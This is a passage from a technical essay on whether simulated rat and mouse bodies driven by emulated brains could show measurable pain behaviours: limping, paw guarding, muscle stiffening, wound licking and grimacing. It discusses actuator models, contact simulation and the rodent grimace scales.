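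Even with inflammation, gait tracks soreness only loosely. In the 2016 study, gait recovered within about a week while the paw was still oversensitive, so a normal gait doesn't rule out a sore paw. When Sheahan and colleagues inflamed both hind paws of their mice, paw pressure fell by only 8.6%. A mouse with two equally sore hind paws has no good hind leg to lean on, so the symmetry index could be zero however much both paws hurt.

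Researchers also disagree about whether a limp reflects continuous pain or pain that walking causes. *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents* points out that every step presses on the injured limb, so walking itself may be the painful stimulus. If so, an emulated rat would limp properly only if the load on its simulated paw affected its damage-sensing neurons. A pain signal that stayed the same regardless of load might produce a different gait, since stepping lightly would give the rat no relief.

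### The simulated rat's legs and paws

Rat v2 has the leg joints and commands it needs to limp, and its lower-back commands can help it lean. Each paw has two force sensors, one under the toes or fingers and one under the heel or palm, so an observer can read the load on each paw directly. The 2019 version showed only whether a paw was touching something.

The physics engine also computes forwards and sideways forces, which matter because lameness changes braking as well as support. In *Fore-Aft Ground Force Adaptations to Induced Forelimb Lameness in Walking and Trotting Dogs*, dogs with one lame foreleg braked less with that leg and more with the opposite foreleg. An observer could check for a similar shift in a simulated rat.

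Timing is almost as easy to measure. Bhattasali and colleagues simulated the physics at one-millisecond intervals, fine enough to detect the 16-millisecond difference in the example above. Their controller issued commands only every 30 milliseconds, so it could not shorten a step by so little by sending a command earlier, though it could do so by changing the strength of a command.

Carrying a paw clear of the floor may be harder. When Bhattasali and colleagues' simulated rat swings a leg forwards, its knee and elbow bend less than a living rat's. The researchers suggest that the cause could be the neural circuit or the body. Commanding one hind leg to fold while the other three legs support the rat could test the body alone.

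### What could make one leg different

In the spinal-circuit controller Rat NCAP, a single command representing input from the brainstem sets the speed. Each leg has one group of simulated neurons for flexing and another for extending. The two groups inhibit each other, so the leg alternates between swinging and supporting the body. Other neurons coordinate the legs. A further stage converts the rhythm into commands for individual joints, and feedback from the leg adjusts these commands.

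The left and right hind legs share the same connection weights for feedback and joint commands, and so do the two forelegs. The brainstem command is also the same for both sides. In normal walking, the two hind legs therefore make the same movements half a stride apart. A lasting limp on one side would need different feedback from that side, unless someone made the controller or the body asymmetric.

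Each hind leg sends back readings from its six controlled movements and its two paw sensors. These signals adjust only that leg's own rhythm and movements, and the other legs respond through the neurons that coordinate them. This is a reasonable arrangement for a limp, but none of the signals reports tissue damage. A modeller could add one, for example

*n* = *g* × max(0, *f* − *f*₀)

where *f* is the force on the paw, *f*₀ is the force at which the damage-sensing neurons start to respond, and *g* sets how strongly they respond. In a healthy paw, *f*₀ would be above any force that occurs in walking. Inflammation would lower it, perhaps to 0.5 newtons, and each step with that paw would then produce a signal until the leg eased off.

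The signal would also need connections that reduce support and start the next swing. The limp would be evidence about an emulation only if those connections came from the animal's measured wiring and not from the modeller. Using the same weights on both sides would not prevent this reflex, because only the sore paw would trigger it. But a rat that kept limping out of habit after the signal stopped would need different weights, or some kind of memory, on the two sides.

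Bhattasali and colleagues produced abnormal gaits by altering the simulated circuit. They focused on two groups of neurons, V0 and V3, that help coordinate the left and right legs. At 0.4 metres per second, the intact model trots, moving diagonally opposite legs together. They reduced the output of the V0 neurons in small steps, running 30 trials at each step for each of three trained models. The simulated rat kept trotting until the output fell to about 35% of normal, and by about 10% it had switched to bounding, with its left and right legs moving together. Living mice without V0 neurons also bound. Silencing the V3 neurons they tested left the trot intact.

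These experiments show that changing specific neurons can recognisably change the gait of a simulated body. Each change affected a whole population of neurons rather than one side of it, so none produced a limp. A bounding rat can load its left and right feet equally, so its symmetry index for force could be close to zero even though its gait is abnormal. The abnormality shows in the timing of its feet, because the left and right land almost together in a bound, whereas in an ordinary walk or trot the right foot lands about halfway between two landings of the left.

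The sudden switch from trotting to bounding also suggests that the severity of a limp could be a poor guide to the strength of a pain signal. If the signal acted on a circuit like this one, doubling it might have no visible effect at one level and change the whole gait at another.

### Muscle-driven mouse legs

Mouse models have more realistic muscles, which helps with the question of weakness. Charles, Cappellari and Hutchinson (2018), in *A Dynamic Simulation of Musculoskeletal Function in the Mouse Hindlimb During Trotting Locomotion*, filmed five mice trotting over a small force plate. They fed the joint angles and ground forces from one representative trial into a model of the pelvis and right hind leg with 42 muscle-tendon units. The software calculated the net turning force at each joint, then divided it among the muscles in the way that minimised the sum of their squared activations.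 Squaring makes heavy use of one muscle count for more.

This method works backwards from a recorded movement, so it cannot predict that a mouse will limp. But it could take a recording of a lame mouse and estimate which muscles it was using differently. Researchers already use similar models of the human body to look for possible causes of abnormal gaits, as Charles and colleagues note, and to simulate the effects of surgery on muscles and tendons.

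The model has some weaknesses for studying a painful gait. Charles and colleagues left out the sideways ground forces because the measurements were too noisy. This matters because a rat with a sore knee puts its paw out to the side. The calculation also assumes that the animal uses its muscles economically, so it would tend to leave out the extra tension if a mouse tensed opposing muscles to protect a joint.

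The later mouse model with spinal reflexes, mentioned in the previous section, simulates movement from neural activity. It has four muscle-driven legs, so it could take weight off one and put more on the others. A modeller could make it limp either by weakening the calf muscles on one side or by adding a damage signal from one paw. Comparing the two gaits would give observers a reference for telling weakness from pain. A sore animal often slows down, though, so the model's fixed-speed controller would first have to handle changes of speed.

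### Telling a painful limp from other limps

In living animals, pain, weakness and mechanical damage usually occur together. The rats with a cut knee ligament and cartilage had an unstable joint that may also have been painful, and either the instability or the pain could have made them limp. In a simulation, a modeller can separate these causes by sending a damage signal from a healthy leg, or loosening a knee without sending any signal, and seeing how each changes the gait.

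A modeller can easily check whether a simulated rat has a weak leg. The model file lists the strength of each actuator, and commanding both hind legs to push as hard as they can would show whether they are equally strong. If they are, and the rat still presses less hard with one foot, the cause lies in the neural activity or the controller.

A bad controller is harder to rule out as the cause of an abnormal gait. Bhattasali and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks, without the spinal circuitry, to control the same rat. These networks kept stepping even when the target speed was zero, with irregular footfalls, and one of them held the body in abnormal postures and took small, repetitive steps. An observer who saw only the videos might reasonably have thought the rat was hurt, although no part of the simulation represented an injury.

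Filming the same simulated animal before any injury would catch most such problems. A stronger test is to move the damage signal from the left paw to the right. The limp should change sides if the signal causes it, but will probably stay on the same side if the cause is an uneven controller. Blocking the signal should also restore the normal gait, as diclofenac did in the rats with inflamed ankles, though perhaps not straight away. Inflammation can leave neurons in the spinal cord overactive, and an accurate emulation would reproduce that.

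## Guarding and wound tending: muscle stiffness and contact between body parts

A rat with a sore leg may protect it while sitting by holding the paw off the floor, tensing the muscles around the joint, or licking the wound. The simulated rats can hold up a paw fairly well. Tensing and licking are harder because they depend on separate opposing muscles and contact between body parts, which modellers often leave out to save effort.

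### Two meanings of guarding

Doctors use the word "guarding" when a patient's muscles tense as they press on a sore belly. Researchers also use it when a rat holds an injured paw off the floor. These behaviours need different things from a simulated body, so this section calls the first "stiffening" and the second "shielding". An animal can do both at once.

The foot score described earlier, which runs from 0 to 24 over an hour, measures shielding. In *Influence of androgenic blockade with flutamide on pain behaviour*, control rats had a median score of 14 two hours after an incision in the sole of one hind paw, and a median of 1 a week later. Sugiyama, Kang and Brennan (2017), in *Muscle Reactive Oxygen Species (ROS) Contribute to Post-Incisional Guarding*, also scored the uninjured hind paw and used the difference between the two paws' scores, so a rat that often lifts both feet does not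 appear to be guarding. Other researchers use other scales. In *Environmental enrichment reduces adolescent anxiety- and depression-like behaviors of rats*, 1 means a mild shift of weight and the top score, 3, means a foot held fully off the floor, whereas a 3 on the 0-to-24 scale is close to the minimum.

How much a rat guards a wounded paw depends on how deep the wound is. In *Guarding Pain and Spontaneous Activity*, rats with a cut through the skin alone guarded the paw moderately, and only on the day of the operation. Rats with a cut through skin and deeper tissue guarded it for five days. Xu and Brennan, in *Comparison of skin incision vs. skin plus deep tissue incision*, also concluded that the deep tissue injury was critical. To make an emulated rat guard its paw, a researcher would probably have to activate the neurons that serve the foot muscles. Activating only those that serve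 the skin might make the rat quicker to pull away from a touch, but it might still stand on the paw normally.

Drugs can also reduce guarding without changing withdrawal. Sugiyama and colleagues gave rats a substance that blocks TRPA1, an ion channel on damage-sensing neurons. On the day after surgery, a second dose of 150 mg/kg lowered the average guarding score from 5.2 to 1.7 within an hour. In another experiment, the same substance did not change how readily rats pulled the paw away from heat or a nylon filament. Low doses of morphine also reduce guarding, which supports the view that guarding reflects continuing pain.

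Researchers measure stiffening by implanting two fine wires in the external oblique, a muscle in the wall of the abdomen, and later recording the muscle's electrical activity (its electromyogram) while they inflate a small balloon in the animal's colon. In *Toxoplasma gondii chronic infection decreases visceral nociception through peripheral opioid receptor signaling*, conscious mice received pressures of 15, 30, 45 and 60 mmHg for ten seconds each, with at least five minutes' rest in between. The rats in *Microglia-mediated BLA glutamatergic neuronal hyperactivity in the BLA-ACC pathway* received 40 and then 60 mmHg for 20 seconds each, with three repeats of each pressure. Researchers interpret a larger electrical response to the same pressure as greater sensitivity.

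*Local Colonic Administration of a Serine Protease Inhibitor Improves Post-Inflammatory Visceral Hypersensitivity* classifies this contraction as a nociceptive reflex. Sessle and Murray (2025), in *Applicability of the theory of pain-sensorimotor interactions to orofacial pain*, argue that pain cannot trigger such a reflex, because the reflex circuits lie in the spinal cord and brainstem, while experiencing pain mainly involves the cortex. The damaging stimulus triggers the reflex, whether or not the animal feels pain. Shielding a paw for days, when nobody is touching it, is therefore better evidence that a rat is in pain than a 20-second tightening of its belly around a balloon.

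Shielding is also easier to simulate, because Rat v2 can fold its leg and measure the force on each paw. A foot score of 2 would normally correspond to no force. To separate a 1 from a 0, researchers would need a force threshold, which they could set by measuring how hard a living rat has to press before its wound blanches. A rat may also rest its toes on the floor while lifting the rest of the sole, which the separate toe and heel sensors would detect.

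### Why a torque actuator loses the tension

Stiffening usually involves co-contraction, in which opposing muscles contract together. According to Sessle and Murray, a damaging stimulus to an animal's face or mouth typically makes the jaw open, as the muscles that open it become more active and the muscles that close it become less active. But sometimes both sets become much more active at once.

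Rat v2 controls the jaw with a single torque command. If a living rat's opening muscles pull with 3 units of torque and its closing muscles pull with 3 units the other way, the net torque is zero, as it is when the muscles are relaxed. The tensed muscles still resist if someone pushes on the jaw. A torque actuator receives only the net value, so the command is the same for a clenched jaw and a slack one. In the simulation, the only resistance comes from the joint's springiness and damping, which the brain cannot change.

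A controller could imitate the missing resistance by detecting the movement and commanding an opposing torque. But the controller for Rat v2 issues new commands only every 30 milliseconds, so it would respond later than a tensed muscle, which starts to resist as soon as something stretches it.

Position actuators have a different fault, which is that no command changes their stiffness. The simple knee described earlier had one, and its torque included the term 10(*u* − *q*), where *u* is the target angle, *q* is the actual angle and 10 is the stiffness. The knee therefore resists a push equally whether the brain is trying to tense the leg or relax it, and an observer who pushed on it might think that a comfortable animal was guarding.

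### Two springs at each joint

The layer of software that Bhattasali and colleagues placed between brain model and body can avoid both problems. In its flexor-extensor version, the brain model sets two activations for each joint, *a*_flx for the muscle that bends it and *a*_ext for the muscle that straightens it. Each activation lies between 0 and 1. The software then computes the torque as

τ = *a*_ext *k*_ext (*q*_ext − *q*) + *a*_flx *k*_flx (*q*_flx − *q*)

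Each muscle acts as a spring. *k*_ext and *k*_flx are the stiffnesses of the springs at full activation, and *q*_ext and *q*_flx are the joint angles at which they would go slack. Both slack points lie beyond the limits of the joint, so the springs stay stretched and can only pull, as muscles do. The stiffness of the whole joint is

*k*_eq = *a*_ext *k*_ext + *a*_flx *k*_flx

Bhattasali and colleagues made the two springs equal, each with a stiffness of *k*/2, and placed their slack points at equal distances from the middle of the joint's range. If the middle counts as zero and the distance is *A*, the torque simplifies to

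τ = (*k*/2) [(*a*_ext − *a*_flx) *A* − (*a*_ext + *a*_flx) *q*]

At the midpoint *q* is zero, so the second term vanishes. If the activations are equal, the first term vanishes too, and the net torque is zero however hard the muscles pull. The stiffness, meanwhile, is *k*/2 times the sum of the activations. The table shows what happens when the brain raises both activations from 0.2 to 0.9, with *A* set at 60 degrees and *k* measured in torque per degree.

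| Activation of each muscle | Extensor torque | Flexor torque | Net torque | Stiffness | Movement under a push of 1.8*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +6*k* | −6*k* | 0 | 0.2*k* | 9° |
| 0.9 | +27*k* | −27*k* | 0 | 0.9*k* | 2° |

The joint becomes four and a half times as stiff without moving, so a video of the resting animal would not show the change. An observer could detect it by applying the same small torque to the left and right knees and comparing how far each one rotates. Reflexes would add to the resistance in a living rat, but in a simulation the observer can exclude them by holding the muscle activations constant until the joint settles. The observer can then restore the saved state so that the test has no lasting effect on the emulated brain.

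The difference could be much smaller in practice. Bhattasali and colleagues start training with both activations at 0.8 in the standing pose. Training can lower them, but if they stay near 0.8, a healthy rat is already quite stiff and can't become much stiffer. A push that moved its knee by 10 degrees would still move a fully tensed knee by 8 degrees. Observers should therefore measure the uninjured animal's stiffness first.

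This model also has a trade-off between stiffening and shielding. To hold the joint in the table 20 degrees towards the flexed side with no load, the brain has to activate the flexor twice as strongly as the extensor. The flexor's activation can't exceed 1, so the extensor's can't exceed 0.5, and the stiffness can't exceed 0.75*k*. The further a rat folds its leg away from the floor, the less it can stiffen the joint. Real muscles also have limits of this kind, but the exact trade-off here comes from the choice of springs.

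The emulated brain would also not feel the tension. For a resting joint at its midpoint, Rat v2 sends back the same angle, speed and net torque whether activation is 0.2 or 0.9. In a living rat, sensors in the tendons measure how hard each muscle is pulling, and prolonged tension can become painful. A modeller could easily fix this by sending back the two spring torques separately.

The flexor-extensor version is also useful for research unrelated to pain. In walking tests, it followed the target speed more accurately than torque or position control, and the paws moved in smoother, rounder paths.

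### Ekeberg and Hill-type muscles

The flexor-extensor law closely resembles an older muscle model, which Örjan Ekeberg published in 1993 for simulating a swimming fish. Leaving out damping and passive forces, the Ekeberg muscle gives a torque of

τ = *k*ₐ(*a*_ext − *a*_flx) + *k*ₛ(*a*_ext + *a*_flx)(*q*_rest − *q*)

The first term moves the joint towards the more active muscle. The second pulls it back to a resting angle, *q*_rest, and is stiffer when both muscles are active, so this model can also represent co-contraction.

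The Ekeberg muscle model can fail at extreme joint angles. Bhattasali and colleagues point out that each muscle has a slack point at a distance of *k*ₐ/*k*ₛ from the resting angle, and that this point can fall within the joint's range. If the distance is 30 degrees and the animal has folded its leg by 45 degrees, activating the flexor pushes the leg open again. A simulated rat trying to shield a paw by tucking it tightly under its body would then extend the leg instead. A modeller can prevent this by choosing the two constants carefully.

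Hill-type muscles, like those in the mouse's legs, are more realistic. A common form of the equation is

*F* = *F*_max [*a* · *f*_L(*l*) · *f*_V(*v*) + *f*_P(*l*)]

where *F* is the muscle's force, *F*_max its greatest force at rest and *a* its activation. The function *f*_L describes how force depends on the muscle's length *l*, *f*_V how it depends on the speed *v* at which the muscle is changing length, and *f*_P the passive pull of stretched tissue. The joint torque is the sum of every muscle's force multiplied by its leverage.

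With these muscles, co-contraction makes a joint resist a sudden knock more than a slow push, because an active muscle pulls harder when stretched quickly. The stiffness also varies with posture. Near the length at which a muscle is strongest, a small stretch barely changes its force, so it adds little springiness even when fully active. An observer using the push test on a simulated mouse should therefore compare both legs in the same posture and push them at the same speed.

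| Type of control | What the brain model sets | Effect of tensing opposing muscles equally |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Net turning force | None |
| Position | Target angle | None, because the stiffness is fixed |
| Position-stiffness | Target angle and stiffness | The joint stiffens if a modeller converts the muscle signals into a stiffness |
| Flexor-extensor | Activation of each spring | The joint stiffens in proportion |
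| Ekeberg | Activation of each muscle | The joint stiffens, but a muscle may push the wrong way at extreme angles |
| Hill-type | Activation of each muscle | The joint usually stiffens, depending on posture and speed |

Realistic muscles still need a controller that tenses them. Zhang and colleagues train theirs to copy filmed movements, and note that many combinations of muscle activity can produce the same movement. Film of a mouse guarding a sore shoulder would show the arm's position but not its tension. Their training can also penalise the sum of the squared commands, which discourages tension much as the calculation for the trotting mouse did. The penalty for holding two muscles at 0.9 is about 20 times the penalty for holding them at 0.2. Adding recordings of muscle activity to the training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would help.

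Observers could also record motor neurons instead of muscles. An electromyogram picks up electrical activity that motor neurons set off, so an emulation that includes the motor neurons of the abdominal wall could provide much the same measurement directly, even though the simulated rats and mice have no abdominal muscles. Similarly, a jaw driven by a torque actuator doesn't show the tension of clenching in its behaviour, but observers can still detect it by recording the motor neurons before the software combines their signals.

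### Licking, biting, rubbing and wiping

Researchers usually measure wound tending by timing or counting it. Sugiyama and colleagues injected hydrogen peroxide, which injured tissue also produces, into the calf muscle of six rats and watched them for an hour. The rats spent an average of 1,675 seconds, nearly half the hour, flinching, lifting or licking the leg. Rats that received a harmless fluid did so for 7 seconds, and rats that received peroxide under the skin did so for 83 seconds.

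Wiping is a common measure of facial pain. Researchers inject an irritant into a rodent's cheek and count the wipes that follow. Rodents tend to wipe a painful cheek with a forepaw and scratch an itchy one with a hind paw, which helps researchers distinguish pain from itch. Ordinary face washing usually involves both forepaws, so repeated one-sided wipes stand out. Rubbing is less standardised as a measure, and biting is harder to interpret. After some nerve injuries, rats gnaw the toes of a numb foot, and researchers have long disagreed about whether pain or the loss of feeling causes this.

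All of these behaviours require one part of the body to touch another. In MIMIC-MJX, Zhang and colleagues allow contact only between the ground and the ends of the body, which in the rat are the four paws and the skull. They say this limits grooming, although their simulated rat still learns to copy grooming movements.

A simulated lick is only a posture with some head movement. The rat sits back, rounds its lower back, lowers its head and raises a hind paw until its muzzle is close to the sole. Rat v2 can open and close its jaw, but it has no tongue. Its muzzle does not press on the paw, and passes through it if the two meet. The walking controller for Rat v2 cannot produce even this posture because it does not control the head or neck. Bhattasali and colleagues do mention grooming as a possible extension.

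Small position errors matter more when simulating licking than walking. In Zhang and colleagues' rat, the fitted skeleton was typically about 5 mm from the filmed landmarks, and the simulated movement strayed about 7 mm from the fitted one. These errors are small compared with a rat's length, but its hind paw is only about a centimetre wide, so a muzzle that touched the paw in the film could end up beside it or inside it in the simulation.

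Zhang and colleagues argue that leaving out self-contact did not harm their results, because the recorded movements already keep body parts from colliding. This is reasonable for copying, since a living rat's paw cannot pass through its head and a faithful copy of its movements mostly avoids this too. But an emulated brain would produce its own movements, with no recording to keep them realistic. It might swing a forepaw towards a sore cheek as hard as a living rat does, and without simulated self-contact the paw would pass through the skull instead of stopping at the cheek.

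Observers could still score some wound tending in a simulation without contact between body parts. They might count a lick whenever the muzzle stays within 5 mm of the injured paw for half a second while the jaw moves. Requiring jaw movement helps exclude rats that are just curled up with their noses near their feet. One-sided wiping would be easier to recognise, since it depends mainly on which forelimb moves and where it goes. Biting would be the hardest to recognise, because without contact a bite looks much like a yawn near the foot.

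### The missing touch

Contact also gives the animal sensory feedback. When a living rat licks its paw, it feels the contact in both its tongue and its paw. It uses these sensations to find the wound, adjust the pressure and decide when to stop. Touching or rubbing a sore spot can also reduce pain, because signals from touch-sensitive neurons can dampen signals from damage-sensing ones in the spinal cord.

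Letting the muzzle and the paw collide would restore only part of this. Rat v2 has touch sensors only on its paws, so it might feel the muzzle on its sole but would feel nothing at the mouth. If it rubbed a wound on its flank with a forepaw, only the paw would register the force. The touch-sensitive neurons around the wound would not fire, so rubbing could not ease the pain in the usual way. The rat in MIMIC-MJX also has a touch sensor on its skull, but that sensor cannot detect grooming while the skull can touch only the ground.

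The duration of wound tending would then be a poor measure of how bad the pain was. An emulated rat might give up after a few seconds because its paw met no resistance, or continue for an hour because nothing it did brought relief. Counting how often the rat starts to lick or wipe might be safer than timing how long it continues, since the first attempt happens before the missing feedback can affect it, but later attempts would still depend on what the earlier ones had felt like.

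Self-contact would also complicate the measurement of shielding. Rat v2's paw sensors measure force but not its source. If a rat lifted a sore paw and held it against its muzzle, the sensors could register a force even though the paw bore no weight. An observer would have to check separately whether the paw was on the floor.

### What the missing parts would cost

Opposing springs are easy to add. For each joint, Bhattasali and colleagues calculate the springs' stiffnesses and slack points from the joint's limits, resting angle, overall stiffness, and greatest torque in each direction. The other versions of their software use the same values, so adding the springs requires no further rat dissections. Researchers would still need to check the springs against recordings from injured animals before they could say that a given amount of stiffening was realistic.

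Modelling real muscles takes far more work. Zhang and colleagues explain that a modeller has to find where each muscle attaches and then tune its strength, often by trying many combinations of values. They used detailed microscope images to place the nine muscles in their mouse arm, which has only four degrees of freedom. *A novel biomechanical model of the proximal mouse forelimb predicts muscle activity* (2025) describes a larger model, with muscles across the neck, trunk, shoulder and limb. Its developers also used high-resolution imaging, and they recorded some of the muscles in reaching mice to check the model's predictions. A model of guarding would need similar recordings from opposing muscles in animals with sore limbs.

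The main drawback of simulating contact between body parts is the extra computing time. A rat with 30 collision shapes has 435 possible contact pairs, compared with five when only the paws and skull can touch the ground. Zhang and colleagues run many simulations at once on a graphics processor, using a version of MuJoCo that slows down badly as contacts increase. For wound tending, it would be enough to let the muzzle and both forepaws touch ten other regions of the body, which would add about 30 pairs.

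The slowdown matters most during training. Bhattasali and colleagues simulate 6,144 rats at a time, and each training run takes about 36 hours. If self-contact made the physics twice as slow, a run could take up to three days, which would be inconvenient but manageable. A finished emulation needs only one body, and the extra contacts would probably take very little computation compared with simulating the brain. Zhang and colleagues expect newer physics software to handle contacts much more efficiently.

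Adding touch sensors to the muzzle, cheeks and flanks would take little computing time. Connecting them to the emulated brain would be harder, since the modeller would need to know which sensory neurons serve which patch of skin. Sensors on rigid shapes would also give poor signals, because real skin dents and stretches under a tongue or paw, and licking a wound tugs at its edges. Soft skin would improve the signals but, like a deformable belly, would slow the simulation.

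## Grimacing: facial muscles and the grimace scales

The simulated rat and mouse cannot grimace, because the jaw is the only part of the face that can move. This is a serious gap, since researchers now rely heavily on rodents' faces to measure pain that continues without a stimulus. Grimacing should be easier to simulate than wound licking, because the movements are small and no part of the body has to touch another.

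### The mouse and rat scales

Researchers in Canada published the Mouse Grimace Scale in 2010. They filmed mice for half an hour before and half an hour after the acetic acid injection used in the writhing test. They took still pictures of the head, choosing moments after the injection when the mice were writhing, and cropped out the body so that posture could not reveal whether a mouse was in pain. Experts on human expressions of pain then compared the pictures and identified five action units.

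Sotocinal, Sorge and colleagues (2011), in *The Rat Grimace Scale*, adapted the mouse scale to rats. They found that pain flattens a rat's nose and cheeks, which normally bulge, whereas it makes a mouse's normally smooth nose and cheeks bulge. The flattening always seemed to happen in both places together, so the rat scale combines them into one unit and has four units in total.

| Part of the face | Mouse in pain | Rat in pain |
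|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Lids narrow or close, sometimes with a wrinkle around the eye | Lids narrow or close |
| Nose | Skin on the bridge bulges | Nose and cheeks flatten, and the crease between cheek and whisker pad fades (one unit) |
| Cheeks | Bulge between the eye and the whiskers | Scored with the nose |
| Ears | Move apart and back | Fold or curl, and angle forwards or outwards |
| Whiskers | Lie back against the face or stand forward, and may clump | Stand forward and bunch together |

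A scorer gives each unit 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate and 2 if it is obvious, then averages the scores. On the rat scale, scorers also give a 1 when they are unsure whether a unit is present, so an average near 1 can result from moderate pain or from a poor image.

### Accuracy and false positives

Seven students scored the mouse pictures after an hour of training, without knowing which mice had received acid. They also judged whether each mouse was in pain, and were right 72% of the time on average. An experienced scorer later reached 97% using high-definition video. In the rat study, scorers were right 81.6% of the time on average, using pictures of rats before and after an injection that inflamed one hind paw. Scorers agreed closely on both scales, at 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. For rats, they agreed most on the eyes (0.96) and least on the nose and cheeks (0.86).

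Sotocinal and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower in rats because some of them, despite having an inflamed paw, may have been comfortable when photographed. The mice were writhing when photographed, so they were almost certainly in pain.

Scorers missed pain in 10.3% of the rat pictures and wrongly reported it in 8.2%. Half the pictures showed untreated rats, so scorers wrongly reported pain in about 16% of those. False alarms matter more when pain is rare. If only ten pictures in a hundred showed a rat in pain, scorers with the same error rates would report pain in about 23 pictures and be wrong about 15 of them. Averaging scores over many pictures of the same animal helps, provided that the errors do not all have the same cause.

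Some scoring errors share a cause. Mice that are sleeping, grooming or sick have some of the same facial features as mice in pain, and the mouse scale's developers advise against scoring pictures of them. Holding a mouse in a restrainer also raised its grimace score before anything painful had happened.

### What the score responds to

Painkillers lower grimace scores. Sotocinal and colleagues gave morphine to rats with an inflamed paw and estimated that 0.8 mg/kg would halve the inflammation's effect on the score. Morphine also reduced grimacing in mice with an inflamed bladder but did not change the faces of healthy mice. Acetaminophen, a weaker painkiller, cut the grimace scores of mice with an inflamed paw by more than half, although they remained just as sensitive to a nylon filament.

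Grimaces fade quickly. Rats with an inflamed paw still grimaced after 24 hours, but only some did after 48 hours and none after a week. After abdominal surgery, rats' grimace scores returned to normal within 12 hours. Rats with a deep cut in the paw guard it for five days, so a rat with a normal face may still be sore. Li and colleagues point out that the face often recovers before the pain has gone, which makes the scales less useful for chronic pain.

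Researchers disagree about whether the grimace scales detect pain from nerve injuries. The mouse scale's developers found no grimace on any of the days they tested after nerve damage, so Sotocinal and colleagues did not use nerve injuries in rats. But Li and colleagues list nerve pain among the conditions in which the scales work well. Until this is settled, an observer could infer very little about pain from a relaxed face in an emulated rat with a damaged nerve.

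In one experiment, the mouse team damaged part of the insula, a brain region that in people is active during pain with a strong emotional component. Four mice with this damage grimaced less after an acid injection but writhed as much as before. If the result holds up in larger groups, a grimace may be better evidence than a writhe that the animal finds its pain unpleasant.

### Automated scoring

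Scoring pictures by hand is slow, and newly trained scorers can disagree. *GrimACE* describes a dark box with an infrared-transparent front, a camera facing the mouse and software that picks out clear pictures and scores them. Its developers trained the scoring network on 1,245 pictures scored by one expert. They excluded two trainees' scores because these differed greatly from the expert's and from each other.

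The software's scores correlated well with the expert's (0.87), but the correlation was below 0.5 for the cheeks alone. Human scorers were also less consistent about the nose, cheeks and whiskers than about the eyes and ears. The software detected a rise in grimacing four hours after brain surgery, even though staff who checked the mice at the cage saw nothing wrong. Scores stayed low in eight mice that had no surgery.

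Automated scoring is harder in rats. Arnold, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *An automated rat grimace scale for the assessment of pain*, built the first automated version of the rat scale. According to *Faces of time*, it detected the action units with 97% precision and recall. But finding an ear in a picture is easier than judging whether the rat is in pain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PainSeeker*, tested whether their program could judge pain in rats it had not seen in training. They filmed six rats before and a day after fitting a spring that pulled on the teeth, and the rats often faced away from the camera. The program classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly, whereas answering "pain" every time would have been correct for 52%.

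The correct answers in that test came from people who had scored the faces, so the program's accuracy measures how well it agrees with human scorers. If they mistook some other discomfort for pain, the program would learn the same mistake.

### The muscles behind the expression

The scales define action units by appearance, so scorers don't need to know which muscles produce them, but a modeller does. *On the Cranial Nerves* reports that rats have 20 facial muscles. The motor neurons for most of them lie in the facial motor nucleus, a cluster of cells on each side of the brainstem. Different parts of this nucleus control different parts of the face.

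| Movement | Muscles most likely responsible | Part of the facial motor nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelids narrow | Orbicularis oculi, a ring around the eye | Dorsolateral (upper outer) |
| Ears move | Levator auris longus and other ear muscles | Medial (inner) |
| Whiskers move forward | Small muscles at the whisker roots; nasolabialis profundus | Ventrolateral (lower outer); lateral edge |
| Whiskers move back | Nasolabialis and maxillolabialis | Dorsolateral |
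| Nose and cheeks change shape | Probably levator labii superioris and some of the whisker and nostril muscles | Probably dorsolateral and ventrolateral |

The table combines several sources. *Efficacy of LED Photobiomodulation for Functional and Axonal Regeneration* identifies the muscle that closes a mouse's eyelids, and *Selective Denervation of the Facial Dermato-Muscular Complex in the Rat* describes the ear muscle and the levator labii superioris, one of the main muscles that move the whisker pad. *Somatotopy in the Medullary Dorsal Horn* provides the general map of the nucleus, and *Circuits in the Ventral Medulla That Phase-Lock Motoneurons* provides the finer map of the whisker muscles.

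The last row is the least certain. The same muscles might make a mouse's cheek bulge and a rat's cheek flatten, because the two faces have different shapes at rest. Electrical recordings from these muscles during grimaces would help show whether they do.

The dorsolateral part appears twice because the neurons that narrow the eyes lie near others that pull the whiskers back. Someone who knew only a neuron's rough location could mistake one signal for the other, so an emulation would need to record which muscle each motor neuron supplies. *Constructing an adult orofacial premotor atlas in Allen mouse CCF* (Takatoh, Park and colleagues, 2021) maps the neurons that send signals to the motor neurons of the face and mouth. A modeller could use this atlas to help check that the emulated nucleus receives the right inputs.

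The facial motor nucleus does not control everything visible in the face. A separate muscle, with motor neurons in the oculomotor nucleus, lifts the upper eyelid. A mouse's eyes also bulge in time with its jaw when it grinds food with its back teeth, probably because the chewing muscles wrap around the base of the eye socket, according to *Cheese3D enables sensitive detection and analysis of whole-face movement in mice* (Daruwalla, Nozal Martin and colleagues, 2026).

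### The simulated rat's face

Rat v2 has two head commands, which tilt the head and open the jaw. Neither grimace scale includes these movements, so the rat can show none of the four rat action units. The whole-body mouse has no facial muscles, so it can show none of the five mouse action units.

Someone could still score a picture of Rat v2 on the rat grimace scale. On that scale, the loss of the crease between cheek and whisker pad is a sign of pain, and an artist could easily leave out a crease that small. A scorer might then give the nose and cheeks a 2 in every picture. If the other three units scored 0, the rat would average 0.5 whether it was injured or not.

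The movements the simulated body can make could also mislead a scorer. Bhattasali and colleagues linked the skin to the nearby bones, so opening the jaw could stretch the painted cheek and make it look flatter. Lowering the head could change how wide the eyes appear from a fixed camera. The *GrimACE* software can mark a feature as "not rateable", which is the right score for all four units here because a zero would wrongly suggest that someone had looked for a grimace and found none.

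### Building a face that can move

A simple rat face would need about six extra commands on each side: one for the eyelids, two to turn and fold the ear, two to slide the whisker pad and angle the whiskers, and one for the nose and cheek. That would raise Rat v2's total from 38 commands to 50. A modeller could begin with fewer, but the scores would then be hard to compare with published ones. For example, a real rat that scores 2 for its eyes, 1 for its nose and cheeks, 1 for its ears and 0 for its whiskers has an average of 1. A simulated rat with the same eye and ear scores that couldn't move the rest of its face would average 0.75 if all four units were counted, or 1.5 if only the eyes and ears were.

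A simulated mouse could probably do without cheek movement at first. PainFace, an online scoring program, leaves out cheek bulge and scores the other four mouse units, according to *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis* (2026). In rats, the nose and cheeks changed about as much as the other units, so a simulated rat would lose more of the grimace without them.

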